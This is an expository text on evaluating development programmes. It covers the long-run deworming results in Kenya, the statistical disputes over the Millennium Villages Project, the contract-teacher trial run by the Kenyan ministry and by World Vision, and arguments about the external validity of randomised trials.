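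Test scores did not improve. The estimated effect was −0.03 standard deviations in the first year and zero in the second, and a set of cognitive tests in 2000 also showed no effect. Miguel and Kremer point out that the extra attendance came to fewer than twenty school days over two years, which might be expected to raise scores by less than 0.02 standard deviations. Their tests could not have detected a gain that small. The null result is still evidence against the larger claim that children without worms learn much more in each hour of class.

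### Finding the pupils again

Drop-out can make randomly assigned groups no longer comparable. Suppose deworming helps some pupils find better-paid work in Nairobi, but interviewers look for them only near their old schools. The most successful treated pupils would be missing from the data, and the study would underestimate the programme's effect. Miguel and Kremer mention an earlier deworming trial where this problem was severe. It reported test scores for 89 percent of the treated children but only 59 percent of the comparison group.

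The researchers in Kenya therefore followed people who moved. In 2003 they began tracking a random sample of about 7,500 former pupils. Interviewers travelled across Kenya and abroad to find them, and reached one person in Switzerland. The spread of mobile phones made this tracking much easier. By the 2017–2019 round, according to Hamory, Miguel and colleagues' *Supplementary Information for Twenty Year Economic Impacts of Deworming*, only 47 percent of the sample still lived in Busia, the county where they had gone to school. Another 21 percent lived in Nairobi, 7 percent in Mombasa and 5 percent in Uganda.

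Searching this hard for everyone would have cost too much, so the team worked in two stages. Suppose an ordinary search finds 600 people out of 1,000. The researchers then pick 100 of the remaining 400 at random, search intensively for them and find 60. Each of the 60 counts as four people, because the intensive search covered only a quarter of those still missing. The effective tracking rate is (600 + 4 × 60) ÷ 1,000 = 84 percent, although the team interviewed only 660 people.

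In the actual study, the effective rate after 20 years was also 84 percent of those still alive, based on 4,135 interviews. It was almost identical in the treatment and control groups. Among women the rate was 4 points lower in the treatment group, and among men it was 5 points higher, but chance could explain both differences. Similar overall rates make a large bias less likely, although different kinds of people could still be missing from each group.

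### Living standards after twenty years

At the ten-year round, many of the former pupils were still studying, so their earnings were a poor guide to their later income. Hamory, Miguel and colleagues (2021), in *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming*, studied them when most were aged 29 to 35. The researchers compared Groups 1 and 2 with Group 3, which had also received treatment from 2001, so the comparison measures the effect of about 2.4 extra years of deworming rather than the effect of deworming compared with none. Before analysing the latest data, they named consumption per household member and individual earnings as their two main outcomes.

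The table gives their estimates in 2017 dollars, adjusted for the lower cost of living in Kenya. The ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Average in control group, all rounds | Effect, all available rounds | Effect, 20-year round only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly consumption per household member | 2,156 | +305 (−7 to +617) | +199 (−56 to +454) |
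| Yearly earnings | 1,218 | +80 (−69 to +229) | +85 (−250 to +420) |
| Hourly earnings | 1.07 | +0.14 (−0.02 to +0.30) | +0.26 (−0.01 to +0.53) |

The first effects column contains the study's best-known results, a 14 percent gain in consumption and a 13 percent gain in hourly earnings. Every interval in the table includes zero, and Hamory and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates for their two main outcomes are not significant by the usual standard. The hourly figure also covers only people who worked at least ten hours a week. If deworming changed who was working, the lottery no longer guarantees a fair comparison among these workers.

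The $305 estimate combines two very different results. In the 15-year round, researchers asked only a small subsample about consumption, and the estimated effect among those 726 people was $1,011. Among the more than 4,000 people in the 20-year round, it was $199. The combined estimate also depends on which interviews the researchers include. The main analysis leaves out interviews with former pupils after they won job training vouchers or cash grants in separate trials. Including these interviews lowers the consumption effect to $192 and raises the effect on yearly earnings from $80 to $136.

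Drop-out alone is unlikely to explain the consumption result. Sixteen percent of each group was missing. To cancel the $305 gain, the missing people from the treatment schools would have to consume about $1,600 a year less than those from the control schools, or three quarters of the control group's average consumption.

The pattern by age is harder to explain. Among pupils who were over 12 when the project began, consumption rose by $886 a year, far more than chance would readily produce. Among younger pupils the estimate was −$179. The researchers had predicted in their analysis plan that age would make little difference by this point. They suggest that older pupils gained more because many of the older pupils in Group 3 had left school before the pills arrived, whereas younger pupils in Group 3 received 2.4 years of treatment on average. The older group also gained almost half a year of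 schooling, and the younger group hardly any. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs testing on other data.

A second lottery within the project offers some support. In 2001 ICS asked parents in half of the Group 1 and Group 2 schools, chosen at random, to pay part of the cost, and take-up fell from 75 to 18 percent. Former pupils of those schools later earned $0.22 less an hour than former pupils of the schools where treatment stayed free, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Their consumption and yearly earnings were also lower, but these estimates are too uncertain to conclude much from.

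### The dispute over the data

In 2015 a team of epidemiologists at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine published two re-analyses of the original trial. Aiken, Davey and colleagues (2015), in *Re-analysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming programme*, repeated Miguel and Kremer's calculations and corrected several errors. The most important error affected the estimates of spillovers between schools, because the original code counted only the 12 nearest schools instead of every school within six kilometres. In the corrected analysis, treatment still reduced infections in schools up to three kilometres away, but the effect between three and six kilometres was no longer distinguishable from zero.

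Aiken and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of a total effect on attendance once they included the more distant schools. Hicks, Kremer and Miguel (2015), in *Deworming externalities and schooling impacts in Kenya*, accepted the corrections but rejected that conclusion. They argued that the estimate for distant schools had become so imprecise that adding it to the others only hid a clear effect on the treated schools. This is a good reply if deworming one school does not lower attendance at another, and nobody has suggested why it would.

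The second article challenged the attendance result more directly. Davey, Aiken and colleagues (2015) used methods common in medical trials and analysed each year separately before combining them. They reported odds ratios, where 1 means no effect and a higher number means better attendance. The ratio was 1.48 in the first year (confidence interval 0.88 to 2.52), 1.23 in the second (1.01 to 1.51), and 1.82 for both years together (1.74 to 1.91).

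The combined effect is larger than either yearly effect because the combined analysis also uses the change in Group 2 between 1998, when it had no treatment, and 1999, when it did. Davey and colleagues distrusted this comparison, partly because ICS had missed about a fifth of its planned school visits in 1999, most often in Group 2. They also noted that the staff who recorded attendance knew which schools were receiving treatment. They concluded that there was some evidence of better attendance, "but with high risk of bias", and none of better exam results.

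Hicks and colleagues replied that splitting the data by year reduced statistical power and went against the purpose of a phased design. They also found what looks like a mistake. Davey and colleagues had counted Group 2 as treated from January 1999, but its treatment began in March. Hicks and colleagues then estimated the effect in 32 ways, varying the model, the sample and the weights, and found a clear gain each time. All 32 estimates combine both years. They are good evidence that the result doesn't depend on technical choices, but they don't resolve the doubts about missing visits and about observers who knew which group each school was in. On balance, the original finding that attendance improved in treated schools held up, but the claim of benefits up to six kilometres away did not.

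### Small average gains in other trials

Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, pooled many other deworming trials in reviews in 2015 and 2019 and found no average effect of mass treatment on nutrition or education. A rival review of much the same evidence reported significant gains, above all in weight. Yet *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, which looks back on the argument, shows that the two sides' estimates had become almost identical. The 2019 Cochrane review put the average weight gain at 0.11 kilograms (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.24), and the rival estimate was 0.13 kilograms (0.03 to 0.24). The main difference was that only Cochrane's interval included zero, by a narrow margin.

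Mass programmes treat everyone, including the many children without worms, so the average effect understates the benefit to those infected. *Should the WHO withdraw support for mass deworming?* reports a gain of 0.3 kilograms per infected child, calculated by dividing each trial's effect by the share of children infected. That is more than the difference in a year's growth between a boy at the 25th percentile of weight and one at the median. The calculation assumes that uninfected children gain nothing from treatment.

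The bigger problem is whether the Kenyan results apply elsewhere. Nearly every child in the trial area had worms, and heavy flooding in 1997 and 1998 probably made infections worse. *More Evidence on the Effects of Deworming* (Croke, Hsu and Kremer, 2017) discusses a trial in rural China where about a third of the children had roundworm and infections were light. Sending pills home with pupils lowered the infection rate only from 31.4 to 27.7 percent, and the researchers could not rule out zero effect on nutrition, cognition or school performance. Because infection hardly changed, the trial cannot show much about the benefits of removing worms, but it does show that handing out pills need not produce the Kenyan gains.

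The weight estimates make a 14 percent gain in consumption more surprising, since it is unclear how such a small average change in health could lead to it, but they do not settle whether deworming raises adult incomes. Hamory and colleagues do not claim to have identified the mechanism. *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* describes some supporting evidence from a separate randomised programme in Uganda, in which children with more years of deworming scored 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations higher in literacy and numeracy seven to eight years later.

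### Acting on a doubtful estimate

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, helped pay for the twenty-year study. In its cost-effectiveness model, it multiplied the estimated long-run gain by 0.13 to account for the likelihood that the true effect is much smaller, and adjusted further for places with fewer worms. It still recommended deworming charities for about a decade. In 2022 it dropped them from its list of top charities, which it now reserves for programmes with stronger evidence, but it remained willing to fund some of their work.

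Deworming can still be worth funding after so large a discount because a large programme costs less than a dollar per child per year. Hamory and colleagues calculate that it would earn a yearly return of 10 percent if it raised adult incomes by $7.99 a year between the tenth and twenty-fifth years after treatment, including the cost of the extra teachers that better attendance requires. Applying GiveWell's discount to the uncertain earnings estimate of $80 leaves $10.40, which is above that threshold. If the effect were halved again because fewer children had worms, the remaining $5.20 would fall short. A donor can therefore reasonably fund deworming in heavily infected areas while thinking it quite likely that the long-run benefit is close to zero.

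### When the answer depends on the date

The Kenyan effect faded as a percentage of earnings but not in dollars. The estimated gain in yearly earnings was $87 after ten years, $83 after fifteen and $85 after twenty. Over the same period, the control group's average earnings rose from $330 to $2,133, so the gain fell from 26 percent of that average to 4 percent.

In 2008 the Ugandan government gave groups of young adults in the north about $400 a person to learn a trade and buy tools, choosing by lottery among eligible groups. Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez found that four years later the recipients earned 38 percent more than the control group. After nine years the two groups had similar earnings and consumption, although the recipients still owned more and were more likely to practise a skilled trade. The control group had caught up through small businesses and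 casual work; the recipients had not fallen back into poverty. A further survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, about twelve years after the grants, found signs that the recipients were ahead again.

An evaluator who stopped after four years might have expected the gain to last a lifetime, while one who began after nine might have missed several years of extra income and called the grants a failure. For a one-off grant, the total gain matters more than the difference in any single year.

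Education and training can produce the opposite pattern. Job Corps participants, for example, earned little at first and gained later. Bouguen, Huang and colleagues (2018) therefore advise, in *Using RCTs to Estimate Long-Run Impacts in Development Economics*, against assuming that a programme with no early effect will never have one.

Development economists have run thousands of randomised trials, but few researchers have checked whether the effects last. A World Bank review of early childhood programmes found only one study that reported later employment and earnings. Bouguen and colleagues found benefits in most of the long-run studies they identified. They warn that the programmes in these studies may not be typical, because researchers and donors choose which programmes to follow and may favour those that already look promising.

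## The Millennium Villages: progress claimed without a comparison group

The charity behind the deworming project started in some schools before others, which gave researchers a comparison group. The Millennium Villages Project also began in western Kenya, in 2004, and it too reached its villages in stages. But it did not choose the order at random, and for the first few years its staff collected no data on villages outside the project. The project's leaders and its critics argued for more than a decade about what it had achieved.

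### Everything at once

In 2000 world leaders adopted the Millennium Development Goals, which included halving extreme poverty and cutting child deaths by two thirds by 2015. Jeffrey Sachs, a Columbia University economist who advised the UN secretary-general on the goals, thought many African villages were too poor to make the investments that would lift them out of poverty. The Millennium Villages Project, which he led, made many of those investments at once. It subsidised fertiliser and better seeds, gave out mosquito nets, and built clinics, schools, roads and water points. By the end of 2006 it was working in 14 clusters of villages in ten countries.

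The promoters of the Millennium Villages project promised to show that people in the poorest parts of rural Africa could escape extreme poverty in five years. The project cost $150 per villager per year, about as much as a typical villager earned, according to Clemens and Demombynes (2010), in *When Does Rigorous Impact Evaluation Make a Difference*. Sachs was calling for $1.5 billion a year in aid for such villages in Kenya alone before anyone had published an evaluation.

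Similar projects had a poor record. In the Southwest Project in China in the late 1990s, incomes in the chosen villages grew faster than elsewhere until the funding ended. Five years later, living standards had improved just as much in the villages left out.

*Reconciling Evaluations of the Millennium Villages Project* (Gelman, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), which Sachs co-wrote, gives two reasons why the project did not use a randomised trial. The first is that earlier studies had shown that the individual measures worked, so the project aimed to find out whether anyone could deliver them together on a fixed budget. The second is that the project lacked the money to work with control villages, and especially to offer them the package later. In 2006 Sachs had also raised an ethical objection to surveying villages intensively while doing nothing for them.

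### Mobile phones in Sauri

In 2010 the project published three-year results from five sites. It listed a rise in mobile phone ownership, from 10 to 40 percent of households, among the "biggest impacts" in Sauri, the Kenyan site. This before-and-after comparison counts all 30 percentage points as the project's impact, which is correct only if ownership would have stayed at 10 percent without the project.

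Michael Clemens and Gabriel Demombynes, economists at the Center for Global Development and the World Bank, checked this against public household surveys. In the rural parts of Nyanza, the province around Sauri, phone ownership rose from 4 percent in 2003 to 53 percent in 2008. There was no survey in 2005, when the project's own figures for Sauri begin, so they assumed steady growth between the two dates. That puts the region at 23.6 percent in 2005 and its gain over the next three years at 29.4 points. They then subtracted the region's change from Sauri's, a method called difference-in-differences:

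Effect = (Sauri after − Sauri before) − (region after − region before) = (40 − 10) − (53 − 23.6) = 0.6 points

Almost all of the gain was happening anyway, and even this estimate may overstate the project's effect. If ownership in the region grew by a constant percentage each year, as ownership of new technologies often does at first, it was about 11 percent in 2005 and then rose by 42 points, 12 more than in Sauri.

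Difference-in-differences allows the two places to start at different levels. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that both would have changed by the same amount without the project. This assumption failed in LaLonde's comparison of earnings growth.

The next table applies the method to other outcomes in Sauri. Levels are percentages, and changes are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Sauri 2005 | Sauri 2008 | Change in Sauri | Change in rural Nyanza | Difference-in-differences |
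|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households with a mobile phone | 10 | 40 | +30 | +29 | under +1 |
| Young children sleeping under a treated net | 10 | 62 | +52 | +31 | +21 |
| Children vaccinated against measles | 67 | 98 | +31 | +19 | +12 |
| Adults tested for HIV in the past year | 14 | 58 | +44 | +16 | +28 |
| Births with a skilled attendant | 51 | 46 | −5 | +7 | −12 |
| Children under two who are stunted | 62 | 38 | −24 | −2 | −22 |

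The project probably sped up the spread of bed nets and HIV tests. Stunting (being very short for one's age) also fell more in Sauri than in the surrounding region. But it is harder to believe that stunting would have followed the region's trend without the project, because Sauri's rate started at about twice the region's and had much further to fall.

Clemens and Demombynes (2013) report in *The New Transparency in Development Economics* that the gains, averaged over all the indicators and three countries, were roughly half of what the project had claimed. They did not present this as the true effect, because the project had chosen places with political support and willing communities, which might have improved faster than their neighbours even without the project.

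The project's staff replied that the comparison was misleading because governments and charities were providing similar help in the surrounding areas. This objection would be fair if the question were whether mosquito nets work, but a donor deciding whether to pay for a Millennium Village needs to know what it adds to the help the villagers would have received anyway.

### Child deaths and a missing year

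In May 2012 the *Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published the project's own study of nine sites, *The effect of an integrated multisector model for achieving the Millennium Development Goals* (Pronyk, Muniz and colleagues, 2012). Its most striking claim was that deaths among children under five had fallen by 7.8 percent a year in the project's villages, three times the national rural rate of 2.6 percent.

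Two days later Demombynes and Prydz, in *The Millennium Villages Project Impacts on Child Mortality*, a World Bank blog post, pointed out two errors. The first was in the arithmetic. Child mortality had fallen from 113.3 to 88.7 deaths per 1,000 births. The earlier figure covered the five years before the project, so its midpoint was two and a half years before the start. The later figure covered the first three years, with a midpoint one and a half years after the start. The two midpoints are four years apart, but the paper had used three:

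- Over three years: 1 − (88.7 ÷ 113.3)^(1/3) = 7.8 percent a year
- Over four years: 1 − (88.7 ÷ 113.3)^(1/4) = 5.9 percent a year

The second error was in the comparison. The 2.6 percent figure covered 2001 to 2010, and much of that period came before the project and before child deaths began to fall faster in several of the countries. More recent surveys showed a national decline of 6.4 percent a year, so child deaths had fallen slightly more slowly in the project's villages than in their countries as a whole.

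Paul Pronyk, the lead author, accepted the criticism and withdrew the claim as "unwarranted", according to Straight Statistics' *Development gurus forced to eat humble pie*. The *Lancet* posted a corrected version within two weeks. Sachs agreed that the comparison should have used the same period.

The corrected paper still reported a large effect, based on nine comparison sites. Mortality rose there from 90.3 to 96.2 deaths per 1,000 births while it fell in the project's villages, a difference-in-differences of about 30 fewer deaths per 1,000 (confidence interval 2.5 to 58.5). This estimate is fragile. The researchers had added the comparison sites only in the third year and worked out earlier death rates from what mothers remembered. By the end, mortality was only 7.5 per 1,000 lower in the project's villages than in the comparison sites. The other 23 come from the project's villages having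 started with higher mortality, and if that was partly bad luck, some of the fall would have happened anyway. Child deaths also rose in the comparison sites while they were falling quickly nationwide, which is odd. The same paper found no advantage in household wealth, with an index of possessions rising by 19 points in the project's villages and 21 in the comparison sites.

The before-and-after figures, the missing year and the mismatched periods all made the project look better than it was. This need not mean bad faith, since people who expect a programme to succeed have little reason to recheck a welcome number. But it is a good reason for someone other than a programme's promoters to evaluate it, or at least to see the data. When Clemens and Demombynes asked for the project's data in 2011, its staff told them to wait for the end of the ten-year evaluation. The two researchers could check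 the project's claims only because the national surveys were public.

### The final evaluation

For the last evaluation, the project brought in statisticians who had not designed the project. Sachs was still a co-author, but the team registered its methods before collecting the data. In *The Millennium Villages Project*, Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that the 2010 report was wrong to call its before-and-after changes impacts. Because nobody had surveyed a control group in 2005, they used old health surveys and data on climate, soil and travel times to choose, for each of ten sites, at least five villages that had looked similar before the project. In 2015 they surveyed about 300 households in each site and as many in its comparison villages. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the ten sites.

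| Outcome in 2015 | Project villages | Comparison villages |
|---|---|---|
| People living on less than $1.25 a day | 60% | 60% |
| Households with a mobile phone | 72% | 69% |
| Farming households using mineral fertiliser | 66% | 33% |
| Births with a skilled attendant | 91% | 69% |
| Children under five sleeping under a net | 70% | 49% |
| Children under five with malaria | 19% | 34% |
| Children under five who are stunted | 26% | 30% |
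| Deaths before age five per 1,000 births | 62 | 85 |

Of 40 outcomes, 30 were significantly better in the project's villages than in the comparison villages, and none was significantly worse. The biggest differences were in farming and health. The project met ten of the 31 targets it had set. It had promised to end extreme poverty in five years. After ten years, the share of people in extreme poverty was the same in its villages as in the comparison villages, although households in its villages owned more.

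These results are much better evidence than the earlier ones, but selection bias could still explain part of the gap. Mitchell and colleagues had no earlier surveys of the comparison villages, so they could not use difference-in-differences. They also could not match on political support or community commitment, which had both helped decide where the project went. In Nigeria, Ethiopia and Tanzania they had no suitable health surveys and matched on geography alone, and those three sites showed the largest overall effects. They accept that poor matching may be one reason the effects there were so large.

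Eran Bendavid, a Stanford researcher, put the total investment at about $600 million and saw the clearest benefits in maternal health, according to Stanford Medicine's *A look at the Millennium Villages Project* (2018).

### An independent test in northern Ghana

When the British government paid for another site, in northern Ghana, it required an independent evaluation from the start. Clemens and Demombynes think the public dispute was part of the reason. The site received $11 million of British money and covered up to 26,500 people between 2012 and 2016, according to PDA Ghana's *Impact Evaluation of the SADA Millennium Villages Project in Northern Ghana* (2022). The evaluators followed more than 2,000 households in 35 project villages and 68 comparison villages (Itad, *The Millennium Villages Project and the MDGs*, 2018). They surveyed both groups before the work began, so they could use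 difference-in-differences.

*Aiming high and falling low* (Masset, García-Hombrados and Acharya, 2020) reports that some indicators improved but most effects were small. The study found no effect on undernutrition, child mortality or poverty as measured by consumption.

Gelman and colleagues argue that this does not contradict the ten-site study. The Ghanaian site ran for less than five years, and building and hiring took up the first two or three. Estimates from a single site are also imprecise, so failing to find an effect does not show that there was none. The statistical model assumed the same effect every year, which would understate benefits that grew over time. They add that incomes in Ghana rose, even though consumption did not.

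These are reasonable points, and they rule out calling the Ghanaian project a complete failure. But the project had originally promised to end extreme poverty in five years. The evaluation with the better baseline data also found smaller effects, as one would expect if selection bias had inflated the ten-site results. Gelman and colleagues accept that selection bias may explain some of the difference.

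### Would a staggered start have worked?

The project's defenders had a serious case. Sachs expected the parts of the package to reinforce one another, and testing them one at a time would miss that. A trial therefore has to assign the whole package to whole clusters of villages, which is expensive and leaves few units to compare. Masset, Acharya and colleagues (2013) explain in *An impact evaluation design for the Millennium Villages Project in Northern Ghana* that even the independent evaluators there concluded they could not randomise. Withholding nets and clinics also harms people who need them.

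However, the project could never have reached every poor village in Africa, so most would go without it whether or not anyone surveyed them. Its leaders could have listed more suitable clusters than they could afford at first, chosen the first ones by lot, and started in the others five years later. Progresa and the deworming project had used shorter delays in much the same way. A staggered start would have tested the whole package, and directly tested the promise about extreme poverty, without reducing the number of villages helped in the first five years.

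It would not have solved the problem of having too few sites. Clemens and Demombynes calculated that a trial would need 23 pairs of clusters for an 80 percent chance of detecting, for example, a rise in school enrolment from 50 to 60 percent, or fewer pairs if it also surveyed the clusters before the project started. Fourteen early sites and 14 late ones would probably have been enough to detect the large changes in bed net use, but not small changes in poverty.

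It also would not have solved the problem of money. The surveys were affordable, at an estimated $240,000 per pair of villages for four rounds over 15 years. Providing the package in the late villages would have cost far more, and the project struggled to fund even the villages it had. Its spending fell from $66 per person per year in the first half to $25 in the second as donations declined, so it might well have broken a promise to the villages still waiting.

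A staggered start also ends the comparison once the late villages join. It could have shown whether five years of the package reduced poverty, but not whether growth continued after the money stopped. Continued growth was the project's larger claim, and results in the Chinese villages had been disappointing on that point. To test this claim, Clemens and Demombynes proposed leaving one cluster in each pair outside the project and surveying both for 15 years. In 2022, Gelman and colleagues, including Sachs, conceded that the lack of a control group from the beginning had been a shortcoming.

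## Contract teachers in Kenya: a tested result that failed under government delivery

A control group would have shown what the Millennium Villages Project achieved in its own villages, but not whether a government could repeat it elsewhere. Researchers can usually only argue about this question of external validity, but in Kenya they tested it. Contract teachers had raised test scores in earlier randomised trials, and the government wanted to hire thousands of them. In a new trial, the government ran the scheme in some schools and a charity ran it in others. Pupils seem to have gained only in the schools where the charity ran it.

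### One contract, two employers

Kenya abolished fees in public primary schools in 2003, and by 2011 the education ministry reported a shortage of 61,000 teachers. Contract teachers are a cheap way to fill such a gap. They work for a fixed term and earn far less than civil-service teachers, and the school can replace them if they teach badly. In a trial in western Kenya, pupils in a contract teacher's class were 0.3 standard deviations ahead after 19 months. A trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh found a gain of about 0.15 standard deviations across whole schools.

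*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) evaluates the pilot for a national programme. The study covered 192 crowded schools across all eight provinces. A lottery gave 64 of them a contract teacher through the ministry and 64 a contract teacher through World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity. The other 64 got none. Both employers used the same contracts, which paid $67 or $121 a month depending on a second lottery, compared with an average of $261 for civil-service teachers. The scheme ran from June 2010 to October 2011, when pupils sat tests in English and maths.

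The table gives the effects of the offer on test scores, in standard deviations. A gain of 0.18 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. The ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | No adjustment | Adjusted for schools' 2009 scores | Change within schools since 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Vision | +0.15 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Ministry | +0.12 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
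| Gap between them | 0.03 (−0.20 to 0.26) | 0.16 (−0.02 to 0.35) | 0.20 (0.01 to 0.38) |

The gap is clear only after adjusting for earlier scores. In 2009, before any contract teacher arrived, pupils in the ministry's schools already scored 0.14 above the control group, and those in World Vision's schools scored 0.04 above it. Bold and colleagues attribute this to bad luck in the lottery. They had collected the 2009 scores beforehand and were in the room when someone drew coloured balls from bags, so tampering is unlikely.

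If it was bad luck, adjusting is right, because schools that start ahead tend to stay ahead. But the confidence interval for the ministry's adjusted estimate runs from −0.16 to 0.20, which includes a gain as large as World Vision's. So although the trial is fairly good evidence that the ministry's teachers achieved less than World Vision's, it only weakly supports the conclusion that they achieved nothing.

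### Late pay and a union campaign

The ministry found contract teachers about as easily as World Vision did. Some 88 percent of its schools hired one at some point, compared with 86 percent of World Vision's, though its posts stayed vacant slightly longer. The ministry's teachers had more education. Two thirds of them were friends or relatives of an existing teacher or school management committee member, compared with 37 percent at World Vision, but pupils of these friends and relatives did no worse than other pupils.

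The ministry was a worse employer in other ways. Its teachers waited an average of three months for their pay, compared with two months for World Vision's. Each extra month of delay was associated with a gain about 0.06 standard deviations smaller, roughly a third of the difference in gains between the two employers. Monitors visited 85 percent of the ministry's teachers and 96 percent of World Vision's. Unannounced visitors found 63 percent of the ministry's teachers at school, compared with 73 percent of World Vision's, but chance could explain that difference.

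The size of the national programme also provoked opposition from the teachers' union. In October 2010, four months into the pilot, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country without waiting for the results. The union sued and called a national strike. In September 2011, a month before the final tests, the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent.

The agreement did not cover the teachers in the trial, but those who worked for the ministry may have expected it to. A teacher who expects a permanent job has less reason to worry about contract renewal. Among the ministry's teachers, 38 percent thought the union had represented their interests, compared with 15 percent of World Vision's. In the ministry's schools, gains were about 0.3 lower where the teacher had been in contact with the union, and about 0.26 lower where one of the 18,000 worked at the same school. World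 Vision's schools showed neither pattern. Bold and colleagues estimate that the political backlash accounts for about half of the gap.

This part of the evidence is much weaker than the trial. It comes from interviews with 111 teachers, and neither late pay nor contact with the union was assigned at random. Schools with active union members may have differed in other ways that explain the pattern. That is less likely because the pattern is missing from World Vision's schools, where a general difference between unionised and other schools should also have appeared.

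Some versions of the scheme may have worked even under the ministry. The largest gain, 0.53, came from schools that combined the higher salary, hiring by officials, and training the management committee to oversee the teacher. Only four schools had this combination, so the figure is very rough. The government left the training out of the national programme.

### A lopsided draw

The head start of the ministry's schools illustrates a general complaint by Angus Deaton, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2015, and Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science. Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, write the result of a trial as:

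Difference between the groups = average treatment effect + (S₁ − S₀)

S₁ and S₀ are the average contributions of everything else that affects the outcome, in the treated group and the control group. The bracket is zero on average, but it can be large in a single draw, as with the four invented shops. A manual from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank said that a trial had "eliminated all observed and unobserved factors" that might otherwise explain the difference. Deaton and Cartwright point out that this is false of any single trial.

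Defenders of trials reply that the standard error already allows for unlucky draws and tends to shrink as the sample grows. Deaton and Cartwright accept this, and even regard the ability to calculate the likely error as the real virtue of randomisation. They object to researchers who treat randomisation as a substitute for knowing what else affects the outcome. Anyone who knows that past scores predict later ones should first sort schools into similar groups, then draw lots within each group. Bold and colleagues did this with groups of three, but some of the 2009 data were not ready, so they filled the gaps with district averages. Some imbalance remained, so the result depends heavily on the later adjustment.

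Ignoring existing knowledge can also lead to deaths. Deaton and Cartwright describe a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborns with a dangerous lung condition. Its inventors reported that the death rate fell from 80 to 20 percent. Doctors still tested it in randomised trials. In one, four of the ten babies on the standard treatment died, while all nine on the machine lived. The argument for relying on existing knowledge is strong when an effect is that large and doctors understand how the treatment works. Few social programmes meet either condition, and the early claims for the Millennium Villages show how wrong confident experts can be about them.

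### Nutrition lessons in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

Even a perfectly balanced trial measures an effect only among the people who took part. *Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright, 2012) centres on the distinction between "it works somewhere" and "it will work for us". Its main example is a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which taught mothers how to feed their children better and gave extra food to those who needed it. Malnutrition fell quickly, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three quarters of the fall to this project and other nutrition programmes in the same areas. They had not run a randomised trial, so the distinction applies to any evidence from one place.

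In 1995 the Bank approved a similar project in Bangladesh. *Warranting the use of causal claims* (2012) criticises the project for following the Indian blueprint too closely. The changes the Bank made to win over a reluctant government mainly concerned the number of districts and the status of the staff. According to a Save the Children assessment that Cartwright cites, after six years malnutrition was as common in the project's areas as outside them.

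The World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005) found that the lessons had improved mothers' knowledge in the project's areas, but that mothers often failed to act on it. Cartwright's explanation, as *Making your policy work for you* reports it, is that men in Bangladesh usually buy the food and the mother-in-law decides who eats what in many extended families, so educating the mother can achieve little.

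Cartwright uses the term "support team" for the conditions that a cause needs in order to work. Differences in these conditions can change the size of an effect even when the programme stays the same. Suppose the lessons add 0.5 kilograms to a child's weight if the mother controls the food, and nothing if she does not. If mothers control the food in 80 percent of families, the average gain is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 kilograms. If they do so in 20 percent, it is 0.1 kilograms. An evaluator who knows both shares can convert one result into the other, but only after identifying every condition that matters. An average gain alone does not show what those conditions are.

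Cartwright's explanation about mothers-in-law is plausible, but according to the Bank's assessment, gaps between knowledge and practice have many causes. The Bank also found that the extra food did help the most malnourished children. A later trial in Bangladesh, summarised by The Communication Initiative, invited husbands and mothers-in-law to the lessons. The lessons and cash payments together raised children's height for their age by 0.25 standard deviations. This result fits Cartwright's explanation, but the cash and the lessons may have mattered more than who attended.

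A contributor to Boston Review replies that if context matters, researchers should run more trials in more places and design them to reveal how a programme works. Deaton and Cartwright would agree with at least the second suggestion, since they want trials to help explain why things work. In a later essay, *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, Deaton says that the two sides have learned from each other to some extent.

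### Predicting the next site

Once researchers have tested a programme in many places, they can measure how much its effect varies. The International Growth Centre says this makes external validity partly an empirical question. The economist Eva Vivalt has collected the results of hundreds of impact evaluations to measure this variation. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates she collected of how much cash transfers like Progresa's raise school attendance. The estimates range from −8 to +38 percentage points, and all but four are positive. Some of that spread is sampling error in the individual studies. Vivalt also found that programmes run by governments tend to have smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, which matches the Kenyan result.

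This kind of spread limits how accurately anyone can predict the effect at a new site, however many trials have been run. Suppose 25 trials of a teaching programme find an average gain of 0.20 standard deviations. Each trial has a standard error of 0.05, and the true effect varies between sites with a standard deviation of 0.12.

- Standard error of the average: √(0.12² + 0.05²) ÷ √25 = 0.13 ÷ 5 = 0.026. The 95 percent range for the average effect is 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.026, or 0.15 to 0.25.
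- Standard error of a prediction for a new site: √(0.12² + 0.026²) = 0.123. The 95 percent range for the effect there is 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.123, or −0.04 to 0.44.

The programme clearly works on average, but a new site has about a one in five chance of gaining less than half the average. With 2,500 trials instead of 25, the range for the average would shrink to 0.195 to 0.205, but the range for a new site would still be −0.04 to 0.44. Researchers can narrow the range for a new site only by learning why the effect varies.

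The calculation also assumes that the new site resembles the tested ones. Hunt Allcott showed in 2015 that this assumption can fail even after many trials. He studied 111 randomised trials, covering 8.6 million households, of letters from the American company Opower that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. Predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated the savings at the other 101, even after he adjusted for detailed household data. Power companies in more environmentally minded areas had joined first, and many had begun by writing to customers who used a lot of energy and so had more to save.

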